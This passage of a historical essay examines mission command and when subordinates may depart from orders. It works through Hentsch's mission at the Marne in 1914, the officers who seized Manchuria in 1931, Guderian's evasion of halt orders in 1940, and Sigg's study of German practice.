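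Hentsch had already stretched that custom. On 5 September, when First Army had orders to halt and face Paris, he told its staff that it could make the move at complete leisure. The French attack from Paris hit First Army's flank the same day. Edmonds argues that Hentsch must have read Moltke correctly on the 5th, because headquarters trusted him again on the 8th. That is weak evidence, because according to Herwig (2020) in *The Marne, 1914*, Moltke was close to panic and wanted a man who knew the ground.

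### What Hentsch was authorized to do

Moltke talked to Hentsch with two other officers present, then privately at about nine in the morning, and neither man wrote anything down. In the car, Hentsch told Captain König that he regretted having no written orders. He feared he would be made the scapegoat.

There are four versions of the instructions Hentsch received. He gave one himself, and another comes from the 1917 memorandum that closed the inquiry into his conduct. Gerhard Tappen, Moltke's chief of operations, gave a third after the war. Herwig reconstructed the fourth from officers' diaries and later testimony.

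| Version | When Hentsch could act | What he could order |
|---|---|---|
| Hentsch | "In case of necessity" | A retreat of the whole army to a line ending at Soissons |
| Inquiry of 1917 | If the right wing had already started to go back | The direction of that retreat, so as to close the gap |
| Tappen | If a retreat had already started | Coordination of the armies' movements |
| Herwig | If First Army's position made it "necessary" | A general withdrawal of the right wing |

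The versions differ most over who decides. According to the inquiry, Hentsch could act only if troops were already going back. By his own account, his judgment alone could be enough. Tappen added that the officers at headquarters had stressed the need to hold out and avoid any retreat, but he did not claim that Moltke made this part of the instructions, and several German generals publicly doubted Tappen's reliability.

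One point in favour of Hentsch's version is that he told König in the car that he had full powers, before anyone knew there would be a retreat to explain. However, König's evidence reached the official historians in the 1920s, and they found practically nothing in the General Staff's files on the mission. *The Reverse Side of Auftragstaktik part 4* treats the question as still unsettled.

### Two conversations

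Hentsch decided for himself to visit all five armies from the Argonne to the Ourcq, although the crisis was at the western end. The first three he visited were in good spirits. He reached Second Army's headquarters, in a château at Montmort, at 6:45 p.m.

Bülow described an army worn out by a month of marching and fighting. Either he or a member of his staff said it had been burned to "cinders". He wanted Kluck to break off his battle and close up on Second Army's right. Hentsch replied that First Army could no longer do this and would have to retreat, and that he had full powers to order it. Bülow objected that the enemy had not yet broken through. Then news came by telephone that the French had pierced his right wing, and he ordered it back. Somebody first used the word "retreat" during this discussion.

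At 9:30 p.m. Hentsch sent a short message to headquarters in Luxembourg saying that Second Army's situation was serious but not desperate. He did not ask for a decision. At dawn he and Bülow's staff agreed that Second Army could stay where it was if First Army came back to join it; otherwise it would retreat behind the Marne. Hentsch left at six. Later that morning an airman reported five enemy columns heading for the gap, and at 9:02 Bülow announced that he was retreating, without having consulted Moltke or Kluck.

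The drive to First Army, about 50 miles, took Hentsch more than five hours. He passed fleeing wagons and wounded men, and German reservists fired at his car. Shortly before noon he met Hermann von Kuhl, Kluck's chief of staff, who had once been Hentsch's superior. Accounts conflict about what happened next.

According to First Army's war diary, Kuhl argued that the army was in the middle of an attack. Hentsch answered that Second Army was finished as a fighting force, that its right wing had been "driven, not drawn, back", and that First Army must retreat too. He drew the lines of retreat on Kuhl's map in charcoal. He said his instructions would stand whatever further information came in.

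According to Hentsch's report, Kuhl told him in the village street that First Army could not stay if Second Army was retreating. First Army had already ordered its left wing back, and one of the corps said to be winning had just reported that it could not attack. Edmonds prefers this version, partly because First Army's staff wrote the diary entry a day later. Herwig is more sceptical of Hentsch, and finds that he left Kuhl no choice by saying that Second Army had been reduced to cinders and that he had full powers.

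Neither officer sent for Kluck, who was two or three hundred yards away. In *Alexander von Kluck on the First Battle of the Marne, September 1914* (1920), Kluck blamed supreme headquarters for the retreat.

Hentsch's remark about further information is the oddest thing in the diary, because it has a German staff officer telling an army to ignore any change of situation, fundamental or not. If he said it, he had turned his chief's conditional instructions into detailed command. He also seems to have simplified what he brought from Montmort. Sonnenberger points out that he passed on the word "cinder" but not the conclusion reached there, that Second Army could hold if First Army protected its flank. Bülow's retreat had made that conclusion obsolete by noon, but it is not clear when Hentsch learned of the retreat.

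### Applying the test to Hentsch

If Moltke gave Hentsch full powers, or told him to direct a retreat that had already begun, Hentsch did not need to depart from his orders when he reached First Army. All accounts agree that Second Army was retreating by then. The test for justified departure from orders matters only if Moltke wanted the armies to hold, as Tappen implied.

Even on that harshest version, Hentsch does better than François. An order to hold First Army in place made sense only if Second Army would stay beside it, and Second Army no longer would. The British were crossing the Marne, Kuhl had no telephone line to Luxembourg, and a wireless exchange would have taken most of a day at best.

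There is also unusually good evidence of what Moltke would have ordered. On 9 September, without knowing what Hentsch was doing, Moltke recommended a withdrawal along the whole front. When Hentsch reported back the next day, Moltke felt relieved and made no move to reverse the retreat. But Emperor William II, Moltke's superior, had rejected the recommendation and wanted to go on attacking. Hentsch had therefore judged Moltke's wishes correctly but carried out a retreat that the Emperor had just refused.

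Hentsch does worse on the duty to report. Headquarters got his full account only when he returned to Luxembourg at 12.40 on the 10th, almost a day after he had left Kuhl. By Herwig's account, he then told Moltke that First Army had already issued orders to withdraw and that he had only guided the movement. The order to First Army's left wing partly supports this, but Hentsch said in a written statement that he had ordered the retreat in the name of the supreme command. A commander who hears only the version given to Moltke cannot judge how his officer used the authority he was given.

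Another difficulty with the inquiry's version is that it made Hentsch's authority depend on a retreat that others had started. Hentsch had spent an evening telling Bülow that First Army was in danger of envelopment, which he did not know to be true, and that it must retreat. If this helped persuade Bülow to retreat, Hentsch had helped create the condition for his own authority. Herwig still holds Bülow responsible, since a field commander need not take his strategy from a lieutenant colonel.

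### The inquiry of 1917

Despite rumours in Germany, Hentsch was never court-martialled or shot. He had asked for an inquiry in 1914, and the army held one in the spring of 1917. Ludendorff, by then deputy head of the army's high command, signed the findings on 24 May. The inquiry found that Bülow had decided on his retreat "independently", that Hentsch had agreed and travelled on, and that he was then entitled to order First Army back. It also found that he had acted solely on Moltke's instructions and deserved no reproach. Kuhl, who had argued with him at the time, also accepted that Hentsch had not exceeded his authority. Ludendorff asked for the findings to be sent to every divisional staff.

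The memorandum simplifies the sequence of events. Bülow had a conditional plan when Hentsch left at six, and gave the order three hours later. More seriously, the inquiry could not verify Hentsch's account, because Moltke had died in 1916, there was no written order, and the court could only compare the memories of officers who had reputations to protect. It cleared him on the narrow version of his powers, although he claimed wider ones. If Moltke had meant the narrow version and Hentsch had honestly heard the wide one, no evidence could have shown it.

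Ludendorff left historians to decide whether the retreat had been necessary, and they disagree. Edmonds thought it saved the Germans from a worse disaster, since their front was broken, their ammunition was low and no reinforcements were due for days. Herwig believes that Kluck was close to winning on the Ourcq and that he and Kuhl should have refused to retreat. He suggests they could have demanded written orders, which would have taken two days to arrive. Using the request to stall would have been an abuse, but Hentsch could have made an honest demand for a written order on the morning of the 8th, when Moltke was in the room. Hentsch complained to König that Moltke had declined to give him one.

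Written instructions would have shown the inquiry whether Hentsch needed to find a retreat already under way or only to think one necessary. But if the wording had been "necessary", somebody would still have had to decide how bad things had to be, and Moltke could not have fixed that in advance for a battle he could not see.

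## The Japanese officers who seized Manchuria in 1931

The German inquiry of 1917 could not establish what Moltke had told Hentsch to do, but the Japanese army knew in September 1931 that its government wanted good relations with China. A small group of staff officers in Manchuria started a war with China anyway. Within four days their own commander, the commander in neighbouring Korea and the cabinet had all gone along with it. The next year Japan recognized the puppet state that the army had set up.

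These officers trained in an army that had encouraged independent decisions since the 1880s. The army called this dokudan senkō, roughly "deciding alone and acting on it".

### Dokudan senkō in the manuals

Higuchi (樋口), a lieutenant colonel in Japan's present-day army, the Ground Self-Defense Force, traces the idea through the earlier army's regulations in *「指揮の要訣」に見る陸上自衛隊の指揮の出発点*, an essay finished in 2023. Under the draft field regulations of 1889, commanders were to share out responsibility and let each level decide for itself. The more exact regulations of 1900 required an officer to obey orders but use his own judgment in carrying them out. If the enemy was not where the order placed him, and there was no time to consult whoever issued it, the officer had to choose his own way of achieving its purpose.

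After the war with Russia in 1904-05, the Japanese army spelled out the limit on an officer's discretion. The infantry manual of 1909 required him to work out his superior's intent and always stay within it. The field manual of 1914 likewise forbade him to go outside the intent of whoever had issued the order. On paper, officers could interpret an order by its purpose but could not go beyond that purpose.

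The army's reasons for letting officers decide for themselves shifted shortly before the Manchurian affair. Its draft combat manual of 1926 explained that battles change unpredictably and that only officers free to decide could seize a passing chance. The final version of 1929 still gave officers this freedom but left out the explanation. Commentaries of the time justified independent decision mainly as a way to keep junior commanders keen and trusting. Higuchi sees the change as a step towards central control, because the army now treated battle as something it could plan. The change may also have weakened a limit on independent decision. An officer who decides for himself because his superior cannot see the situation has no reason to do so once the superior can see it, but it is harder to say when he should stop if the purpose is to keep up his spirit.

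### How much of this was German

Jacob Meckel, a Prussian major, taught at Japan's Army War College from 1885 to 1888. He complained that Japanese officers wrote orders that left their subordinates no freedom to act. Like Moltke, he wanted commanders to issue short orders outlining the enemy's situation and their own aim, and then not to interfere. He also warned his pupils that they could not tell what was easy from what was impossible, and he expected them to set only missions that a subordinate could achieve.

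The evidence that Meckel influenced the early manuals is good but circumstantial. Japanese translations of his teaching survive, the 1889 draft came a year after he left, and until 1909 the army's regulations were mostly translated or lightly revised French and German texts. Higuchi does not cite any drafter who credits Meckel. The evidence is weaker for the rule about staying within the superior's intent. The army regarded the 1909 manual as its own work. The manual resembles the German regulations of 1906, but officers who had just fought the Russians could have reached the same rule from experience.

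### Gekokujō

Gekokujō, an old phrase for the low overcoming the high, describes juniors who overrule their seniors. No Japanese manual taught it. An officer practising dokudan senkō acts on behalf of a superior he cannot consult, whereas in gekokujō the junior imposes his own wishes even though his superior has stated his, or easily could.

Japanese officers had a habit of disobedience before the army took lessons from the Germans. Orbach's *Curse on This Country* argues that the Japanese army, notorious abroad for blind obedience, was one of the most disobedient in the world. In an interview with the Meiji at 150 Podcast (2019), Orbach traced this to the legend of the shishi, which later officers grew up on. The shishi were samurai radicals of the 1860s who helped to bring down the old regime in the emperor's name. In 1874, eleven years before Meckel arrived, the government cancelled an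 expedition to Taiwan, but its leader, Saigō Tsugumichi, sailed anyway. He argued that a government order could not cancel the imperial edict he held.

### The plot

Japan took over Russia's railway and port rights in southern Manchuria in 1905 and kept a force there, the Kwantung Army, to guard them. By the 1920s Japan shared military control of the region with a Chinese warlord, Zhang Zuolin.

*Planning for War* (2020), a historian's essay on the army's elite staff officers, describes study groups in which graduates of the Army War College worked out a Manchurian policy independently of their superiors. At a March 1928 meeting attended by the future prime minister Tōjō Hideki, one group concluded that Japan needed complete political control of Manchuria to prepare for war with the Soviet Union. Three months later, one of its members, Kōmoto Daisaku, had Zhang Zuolin murdered.

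Prime Minister Tanaka Giichi, a general, tried to punish those responsible. The army preferred to retire Kōmoto quietly. According to the judgment of the International Military Tribunal for the Far East (IMTFE), which tried Japan's wartime leaders in Tokyo, Tanaka's efforts turned the military against his cabinet, and the campaign that followed helped force it out in July 1929.

Colonel Itagaki Seishirō had joined the Kwantung Army's staff that May. A year later he told a friend that diplomacy could not settle Japan's disputes with China, and that Japan must drive out Zhang Xueliang, the dead warlord's son and successor. He and Lieutenant Colonel Ishiwara Kanji planned to provoke a clash and use it to seize the towns along the railway. Three participants later counted twenty-six officers who took part in the plot, knew of it beforehand or helped set up the new state.

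The plot was a badly kept secret. A court official, Kido Kōichi, heard about it on 23 June 1931. The foreign minister, Shidehara Kijūrō, whose policy was friendship with China, received confidential reports shortly before the officers acted. *Planning for War* leaves open how the army minister, General Minami Jirō, learned of the plot, but with so many rumours in Tokyo he would not have needed a special source.

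### From the explosion to the cabinet's consent

On 17 September Minami sent Major General Tatekawa Yoshitsugu to Manchuria to stop the plot. A telegram from Tokyo warned the plotters to act before he arrived. Tatekawa was an odd choice, because the tribunal found that in March he had approved a plan by fellow officers to seize the government in Tokyo, which collapsed when the army minister at the time withdrew his support. *Planning for War* says that he deliberately arrived too late. In a more common version, he reached Mukden, now Shenyang, on the evening of the 18th, and the plotters took him to a teahouse. In both versions he spent the night with a geisha while the fighting began. His failure is therefore weak evidence about whether Tokyo could have stopped the plot, because he was not trying to stop it.

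At about 10:20 that night, a Japanese lieutenant set off a small charge beside the railway outside Mukden, which did little damage. The officers blamed the Chinese, and Itagaki ordered an attack on the nearby Chinese barracks. According to 20th Century Wars' *The Mukden Incident takes place, giving Japan a pretext to invade Manchuria*, 500 Japanese attacked a garrison of 7,000, which fled without resisting. An American memorandum listed in the Office of the Historian's *List of Papers* records a telephone call in which an adviser to Zhang Xueliang said that the Japanese military had got out of hand.

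General Honjō Shigeru, who had commanded the Kwantung Army for only a few weeks, was at Port Arthur, well to the south. 20th Century Wars describes him as furious that his juniors had started a military action without his approval, until Ishiwara and others persuaded him to accept it. He then asked for reinforcements from Korea and moved his headquarters to Mukden on the 19th. To refuse, he would have had to halt troops already in action and disown his own staff, relying on facts that only that staff could give him.

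The National Diet Library's *Manchurian Incident of 1931* records that the cabinet at once adopted a policy of not expanding the conflict. The Kwantung Army kept expanding it, but was short of men. The nearest reserves were under General Hayashi Senjūrō in Korea, then a Japanese colony. Sending them over the border required the emperor's sanction, and the General Staff told Hayashi to wait for it. On 21 September he sent a brigade across without it. The army had long treated this as one of the gravest offences a commander could commit, and its penal code of 1881 prescribed death for anyone who moved troops arbitrarily outside his authority, unless he could not avoid it.

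The cabinet met the next day. No minister spoke for or against the crossing. They noted that the troops had already gone and agreed to pay for them. The emperor then sanctioned the crossing after the fact and warned the chief of the General Staff to be more careful.

### How an accomplished fact binds a superior

Before 18 September the cabinet opposed starting a war in Manchuria. By the 22nd it had to decide whether to order a retreat in front of the Chinese, leave a brigade on foreign soil without funds, and help prosecute a general for a capital crime. Ministers could refuse all three without having changed their minds about the war. Their consent on the 22nd is therefore very poor evidence of what they had wanted on the 18th, and an officer cannot fairly cite it as proof that he read his government correctly.

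The plotters had also arranged for each superior to decide alone and in a hurry, and turning back became harder at every step. Honjō had to decide during a battle. Once he had committed the army, Hayashi could claim to be rescuing comrades, and once Hayashi had crossed the border, the cabinet had to deal with two commanding generals instead of a few staff officers.

No one was punished for the seizure. Tatekawa was not even reprimanded. Hayashi became army minister in 1934 and prime minister in 1937, and Itagaki became army minister in 1938. Other officers learned that they could act without authorization and still be promoted. In 1935 Colonel Sakai Takashi, on the staff of the Japanese force at Tianjin in northern China, had several pro-Japanese Chinese newspaper editors murdered while his commander was away. He blamed Chinese extremists and used the killings to extract a neutral zone along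 the Manchurian border. The army promoted him to major general. According to *Planning for War*, the diplomat Shigemitsu Mamoru noted in his diary that the officers at Tianjin wanted promotions like those their colleagues in Manchuria were getting.

The high command in Tokyo was reluctant to order the Kwantung Army to stop, so it built up the Tianjin force to block it. This produced a second army full of ambitious officers on the Chinese mainland. In July 1937 one of its regimental commanders, Mutaguchi Renya, escalated a skirmish near the Marco Polo Bridge outside Beijing, beginning an eight-year war. Ishiwara, by then a senior officer in Tokyo, argued that Japan had nothing to gain from fighting in China. His army superiors, the prime minister and the foreign minister overruled him.

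### Why superiors gave way

Orbach argues that the government had gradually lost the power to say no to the army. In his dissertation, *Culture of Disobedience* (2015), he describes a series of decisions, each reasonable in itself, that weakened the state's control over its forces. Each time the government let disobedience pass, the next case became harder to confront. Politicians "couldn't go back, only forward," as he put it in Harvard GSAS's *Danny Orbach*, because they had grown so afraid of upsetting the army.

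*Planning for War* puts more weight on agreement between the staff officers and the army chiefs in Tokyo. The chiefs disliked threats to the chain of command, but they also wanted direct control of Manchuria, so they gave in quickly. The essay also suggests that ambition may have mattered more to the staff officers than they admitted, since promotions had been scarce after 1905 and wars created more of them.

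For the army's leaders in 1931, the second explanation fits better. The tribunal found that the General Staff had been studying operations in Manchuria for some time, and that in August Minami had told a meeting of commanders that events there were taking a turn unfavourable to Japan. The tribunal was building a case for a long conspiracy, so its account of who intended what needs some caution, but Minami gave that speech to a roomful of generals. Later events also support this explanation. If disobedience had been mainly a habit, it should have lasted longer, but *Planning for War* observes that plots from below almost disappeared after the summer of 1937. By then the government was making the aggressive decisions itself, and many of the former plotters were rising to the posts where those decisions were made.

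Agreement does not explain why the cabinet did not punish the officers, though, because Wakatsuki Reijirō, the prime minister, and Shidehara did not want Manchuria. Tanaka's fall two years earlier is the best guide to what they feared, and Orbach is more convincing on this point. The officers needed both a high command that half agreed with them and a cabinet that did not dare to punish them.

This makes it harder to say whose intent the officers defied. They went against the cabinet's policy and Minami's attempt to hold them back, but they may have judged fairly well what Minami would have liked to happen if nobody asked him to approve it. When a superior lets it be known that he shares the aim and objects only to the timing or the lack of permission, subordinates can easily read him this way, and he cannot fairly complain afterwards that they misunderstood him.

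### The emperor's true will

Disobedient Japanese officers said they were serving someone higher than their superiors, and rarely said they were substituting their own judgment. Under an arrangement Japan had copied from Prussia after the disorders of the 1870s, the chief of the General Staff answered directly to the emperor, not the prime minister. The arrangement was meant to keep politicians from dragging army units into their quarrels, but it also let officers treat the cabinet's wishes as those of an outsider.

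That argument could not cover Mukden, because the plotters had also hidden their plan from the heads of the army. An officer who wanted to defy the General Staff as well had to appeal to the emperor. Orbach calls the emperor a "hazy centre". His authority was absolute, but he seldom made decisions, and his wishes reached the army through advisers, so a rebel could always say that the advisers were distorting them. Orbach reports that some young officers of the 1930s told interrogators that they did not need to ask the emperor what he wanted, because they could learn it by meditating on what was right.

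The young officers had no messenger who could correct them, as one can correct an officer who has misjudged his general's wishes, because any word of the emperor's disapproval came through the advisers they accused. Their case shows the idealized reading in practice. Orbach argues that Japan had adopted the Prussian arrangement without the monarch who made it work. When German authorities deadlocked, their emperor could settle the matter, as William II tried to do during the retreat from the Marne.

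The public also tended to judge rebels by their motives. The Yasukuni Shrine in Tokyo, which honours those who died for the emperor, gradually admitted even some samurai who had fought against his army in the 1860s, because they had sincerely believed that he was on their side. After naval officers took part in the murder of a prime minister in May 1932, the court received some 350,000 petitions for leniency. An officer has little reason to check whether he has understood his master correctly if sincerity will excuse what he does.

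It is less clear how far Ishiwara and Itagaki thought in these terms. The interrogations that Orbach cites are of later rebels who tried to overthrow the government at home. The tribunal's record of Itagaki's views covers Japan's interests and the form of a new Manchurian state, but includes nothing about secret knowledge of the emperor's wishes. He and Ishiwara seem to have appealed to what the nation needed. That appeal is no easier to check, since the government speaks for the nation and they had decided that the government was wrong.

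### Was it only insubordination?

A defender of mission command can reply that this case does not count against the doctrine, because Ishiwara and Itagaki broke every condition in their own manuals. The regulations of 1900 allowed an officer to act alone when events had overtaken his orders and he could not ask for new ones. Hentsch may have helped to cause Bülow's retreat through gloomy talk, but Ishiwara and Itagaki deliberately created their emergency. They also had a telegraph line to Tokyo, and when they learned that a general was on his way with instructions, they hurried to act before he could deliver them. They deceived people whom an honest subordinate would have informed.

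This judgment is right about those two men but less convincing for the generals who followed them. If Honjō believed that Chinese soldiers had attacked the railway he had been sent to guard, his first orders that night were a fair use of dokudan senkō, though the advance on other towns went well beyond guarding a railway. Hayashi marched to help a neighbour already in action, which the Prussian army had praised at Spicheren. But superiors he could reach had told him to wait, so he too fails the test. The doctrine did not authorize his march, but it gave him a respectable way to describe it, which a cabinet looking for a reason to let the matter drop could accept.

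The defender's case also leaves out the soldiers, whose unquestioning obedience allowed a few officers to start a war. *Let the Commander Respond*, a study of Japanese military law, calls this mixture of defiance towards the system and blind obedience to immediate superiors a "paradox of obedience", and argues that it encouraged both mutinies and atrocities. The men who attacked the barracks could not know whether Itagaki spoke for Honjō, and their training gave them no reason to ask.

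There is little evidence that teaching dokudan senkō caused the seizure of Manchuria. Higuchi's essay is about the manuals and does not discuss Mukden, while Orbach emphasizes the legend of the shishi and the political system. The best witnesses for a connection are former officers who reviewed the old army's doctrine in 1951. They concluded that it had praised independent action too highly and that the word dokudan invited misunderstanding. They proposed replacing the word with a milder term for discretion and commanding so that officers would seldom have to decide alone. By 1968 the Ground Self-Defense Force had made a similar change of wording in its field manual. The officers of 1951 had some motive to blame a word for what their colleagues had done. Neither reform would have hindered Itagaki, who acted without asking because he knew what the answer would be.

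## The German tank generals of 1940 and 1941

In France in May 1940, General Heinz Guderian received several orders to halt, argued with the men who gave them, and found ways to keep his tanks moving. The officers who seized Manchuria, by contrast, had struck before an order to stop could reach them. Guderian's XIX Army Corps had three panzer (armoured) divisions and belonged to a panzer group under General Ewald von Kleist, who answered to General Gerd von Rundstedt's army group.

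The Germans planned to push through the Ardennes, cross the Meuse around Sedan and drive to the Channel, cutting off the Allied armies in Belgium. They had not agreed how fast the tanks should go or whether to wait for the infantry. Guderian's orders were only to reach the Meuse and win a bridgehead so that the infantry could cross behind him. Guderian (1960) writes in his memoirs, *Erinnerungen eines Soldaten*, that nobody told him what to do if the crossing went unexpectedly well.

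Guderian told his divisions to make for the Channel. He thought tank units should set out with a ticket to the last station, and with the Channel as the goal, every soldier could keep going even if no orders came for a long time. The instruction was a model statement of commander's intent, but it went well beyond Kleist's orders. Guderian's authority for it was a briefing in March, when he had told Hitler that he meant to go on to the coast and Hitler had not objected.

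### Before and after the Meuse

On the first night of the campaign, Kleist ordered Guderian to turn the 10th Panzer Division towards Longwy, because French cavalry was reported to be approaching the left flank. Guderian asked him to cancel the order, which would have deprived the corps of a third of its strength just before the river crossing. To be safe, Guderian moved the division to a parallel road farther north and told it to keep advancing. Kleist eventually gave way, and the cavalry never came.

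For the crossing on 13 May, Guderian had arranged with an air force general, Bruno Loerzer, for continuous small raids to keep the French gunners under cover. Kleist and another air force general, Hugo Sperrle, decided on a single massed bombardment instead, and Kleist refused to change it. The aircraft still came in small groups. Loerzer explained that night that Sperrle's order had arrived too late to reach the squadrons, so he had held it back. That may be true, but he may also have held it back because he preferred the original plan.

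On the night of 15 May, after crossing the Meuse, Guderian received an order from Kleist to halt and stay within the bridgehead. He protested to Kleist's chief of staff and then to Kleist himself. Finally he brought up the Hentsch mission of 1914, hinting that nervous commanders were about to give up another victory in France. Kleist let him keep advancing for another 24 hours to make the bridgehead large enough for the infantry corps to follow.

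By the end of the next day, Guderian's leading troops were at Marle and Dercy, about 55 miles from Sedan. In Montcornet he had met General Werner Kempf, who commanded a division in the neighbouring corps. Kleist's staff had set no boundary between the two corps, so the generals divided the roads between themselves on the spot and drove on until the petrol ran out. That evening Guderian radioed the panzer group to report the day's progress and that he intended to continue the pursuit in the morning.

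He had good military reasons. His men had captured a French order saying that the flood of German tanks must finally be stopped, which suggested to him that the French command was close to despair. But he had permission to enlarge a bridgehead, and an advance of 55 miles went beyond that. He also had a working radio and could have asked for a decision that evening, but he announced his own. His decision fails the test of a fundamental change of situation that Sonnenberger describes.

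### Reconnaissance in force

Early on 17 May the panzer group told Guderian to stop and to meet Kleist at an airstrip at seven. Kleist arrived on time and, without a greeting, accused him of ignoring the intentions of the high command. When Kleist paused for breath, Guderian asked to be relieved of his command. Kleist was taken aback, then nodded and told him to hand over to the next most senior general.

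Guderian radioed Rundstedt that he would come and report in person. Rundstedt's headquarters told him to stay where he was and wait for General Wilhelm List, who commanded the Twelfth Army. List came that afternoon and cancelled Guderian's resignation in Rundstedt's name. He said the halt order had come from the army high command and Guderian must carry it out. But he accepted Guderian's reasons for wanting to go on, and gave him permission to continue with "kampfkräftige Aufklärung", which the English version of the memoir, reproduced in *Guderian Panzers*, translates as "reconnaissance in force". The corps command post had to stay in the village of Soize, where it could be reached.

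A reconnaissance in force normally means sending enough troops to make the enemy show his strength, but Guderian sent his corps. On the evening of the 17th it had a bridgehead over the river Oise at Moy, 15 miles beyond Dercy. The 2nd Panzer Division was in St Quentin by nine the next morning, and the 1st Panzer Division crossed the Somme near Péronne on the 19th. Guderian did not get back his freedom of movement until that day, when he received permission to advance on Amiens on the 20th. His troops reached the coast on the night of the 20th.

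Guderian kept his command post in Soize as ordered but went forward himself. He set up a second, advanced post and had a telephone cable laid between the two so that he could avoid using radio at the front. According to the German text, this kept the high command's listening service from finding out where he was; according to the English version, it kept the service from overhearing his orders. Either way, he followed the wording of List's condition but defeated its purpose, which was probably to keep a corps commander within reach and therefore close to where he had stopped. Elsewhere in mission command, reading an order literally is the cautious choice, but here it let Guderian exceed his orders while appearing to comply.

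How far Guderian deceived List is less certain. List gave the permission because he found Guderian's argument for continuing convincing, and he may have chosen a vague phrase so that Rundstedt's headquarters could tell the high command that the corps had halted while it kept going. If so, Guderian understood him correctly, and the two of them misled the level above. But a commander who uses vague words in this way can hardly hold his subordinate to a limit later, for example by objecting that three divisions were too many for a reconnaissance.

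Guderian's own officers treated their orders the same way. Lieutenant Colonel Hermann Balck was supposed to hold the bridgehead at Péronne until another unit relieved him, but he left early so as not to miss the attack on Amiens. When his successor complained, Balck told him he could always retake the bridgehead, since Balck had had to take it himself. The French happened not to notice that it was empty. A few days later, when Hitler stopped the tanks on the Aa canal near Dunkirk, Guderian drove to an SS division to check that it was obeying and found it crossing the canal. Its commander, Sepp Dietrich, pointed out that the enemy held a hill overlooking his men. Guderian approved the crossing and sent another division to help.

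Guderian was less tolerant of subordinates who wanted to stop. At Albert, on the 20th, the 2nd Panzer Division proposed to halt because it had almost no fuel. Its officers were presumably the best judges of their fuel supply, but Guderian ordered them on to Abbeville, and they got there by seven in the evening.

### How far to trust the memoir

Most of this comes from Guderian, who wrote after the war and had a reputation to protect. Pöhlmann, in *Hitler’s Commander General Heinz Guderian and the Evolution of German Armoured Forces*, warns that the familiar story of an outspoken tank pioneer held back by timid superiors rests mainly on Guderian's own account. Battistelli, in *Heinz Guderian*, still calls him the creator of the German armoured force, but Pöhlmann argues that Guderian had an able staff and an indispensable superior in General Oswald Lutz. Pöhlmann adds that General Ludwig Beck,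 whom Guderian cast as his chief opponent, had to build up the whole army and could not think only of tanks.

The memoir is least believable on Guderian's state of mind on 16 May. He says that after the day's success it never occurred to him that his superiors might still want to stop at the bridgehead and wait for the infantry. Yet he had spent part of the previous night arguing with Kleist about this, and Kleist had allowed him to keep advancing for one more day. He also calls the danger to his southern flank slight, then describes some uncomfortable hours on 19 May when French tanks under General Charles de Gaulle came within two kilometres of his advanced post, which had only a few light anti-aircraft guns. His account of the cable is easier to accept, because few officers would invent a story about hiding from their high command, though Guderian may have embellished it if he expected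 readers to admire him for it.

The former officer and historian Karl-Heinz Frieser makes a better case for Guderian's superiors than Guderian does. In *Blitzkrieg-Legende*, Frieser (2022) argues that the German leadership never planned the campaign as a "Blitzkrieg". It expected battles lasting years, as in the First World War, and had planned its economy and its military accordingly. On this account, nerves alone do not explain Kleist's halt orders. Generals preparing for a long war had reason to protect their best divisions and to want infantry along the flanks before the tanks went farther.

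Guderian pursued the plan's final objective, reaching the coast, but overrode his superiors' decision about how to get there. François had done much the same to Ludendorff at Tannenberg.

### Moscow or Kiev

In the summer of 1941 the generals disagreed with Hitler about the objective itself. His directive of December 1940 for the invasion of the Soviet Union put Leningrad ahead of Moscow. Once the central army group had broken the Soviet forces in front of it, it was to send tanks north. It could advance on Moscow only after Leningrad had fallen, unless Soviet resistance collapsed surprisingly fast.

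General Franz Halder, the chief of the army's general staff, thought Moscow should come first, because the Red Army would mass its remaining strength to defend it. He did not press the point, but concentrated the most force in the centre and expected that the advance on the capital would follow almost automatically once the armies were deep in Russia. Guderian, now leading a panzer group in the centre, agreed with Halder about Moscow. On 4 August Hitler told the commanders in the centre that Leningrad was still his first objective and that he had not decided whether Moscow or Ukraine would be second. Guderian flew back to his headquarters and began preparing to advance on Moscow.

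Halder could defend himself up to a point. On 3 July he had written in his diary that the campaign was probably already won. If he was right, Hitler's exception applied, and the army could go for Moscow in good faith. But on 11 August he wrote that the Germans had underestimated the Russian colossus, and a week later the army high command was still urging Hitler to let it take Moscow, though the reasons for doing so had almost reversed. Moscow may have been the right choice in both situations, but a man who had settled on it beforehand would also have kept recommending it.

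On 21 August Hitler overruled the army in writing and sent the tanks south. Halder and the commander of the central army group asked Guderian, whom Hitler liked, to change Hitler's mind. Guderian flew to see him on the 23rd and came back supporting the southern operation, to Halder's fury. The attack towards Kiev shattered the Soviet defences in the south, but by Pöhlmann's account it also weakened the drive on Moscow, which stalled in front of the city in December.

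Hitler's wishes changed during that summer, so an officer who wanted to follow them faithfully would have had to change direction more than once. This helps to excuse the field commanders, but it excuses Halder much less. He had known the order of priorities since December and could have argued against it then, when changing it would have done no harm.

In December 1941 several front commanders asked to retreat, and Hitler refused. He dismissed Guderian for insubordination on the 26th. Field Marshal Günther von Kluge, who had just taken over the central army group, handled the same refusal more carefully. David Stahel, a historian of the eastern campaign, notes in *Auftragstaktik (Mission Command)* that Kluge sometimes enforced Hitler's halt order rigidly and sometimes let units fall back on his own authority to avert disaster.

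Guderian was willing to risk his command over the advance to the Channel, but he did not treat every order as a matter for his own judgment. Before the invasion of the Soviet Union, the armed forces high command ordered the killing of captured political commissars and suspended international law in the coming war. Pöhlmann writes that Guderian, like most of the generals, followed these orders and passed them on.

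### Sigg's study of what officers did

We cannot tell how an army of millions behaved from the conduct of three generals in 1940 and 1941. The fullest attempt to find out is Marco Sigg's *Der Unterführer als Feldherr im Taschenformat* (2014), whose title means roughly "the junior leader as a pocket-sized field commander". Sigg traced the idea of mission command through the German army's regulations from 1869 to 1945 and the military press between the wars, then compared it with practice in the wars of unification, the First World War and the French campaign of 1940.

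Most of Sigg's evidence on practice comes from three divisions on the Eastern Front in 1942 and 1943. The 385th Infantry Division was newly raised, the 10th Motorized Infantry Division was experienced, and Grossdeutschland was an elite formation of volunteers. For each division, he examined the men, the choice of officers, the training and the fighting.

Sigg found little independent action at the lower levels. Radio and telephone had improved, and German commanders liked to lead from the front, so superiors could direct their subordinates closely. Officers acted without asking only when something unforeseen happened. Sigg quotes a 1944 paper from the army's head of training for reserve troops: "Deviation from the order 5%, adherence to it 95%." These figures show the proportion a training official had in mind, not a measured count. They are far from the popular picture of German lieutenants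 winning battles by their wits.

In *Det alla officerare borde känna till om uppdragstaktik*, a review of the Swedish translation, Ångström (2025) sums this up by calling mission command an emergency solution in the German army. Officers used it to take a fleeting opportunity when they could not reach their superior, or when earlier planning and exercises gave them good reason to think they knew what he wanted. Otherwise they worked within a planned, hierarchical system. Ångström, a professor of war studies at the Swedish Defence University, expects Swedish officers to find the book controversial, because believing in mission command has become almost part of their profession.

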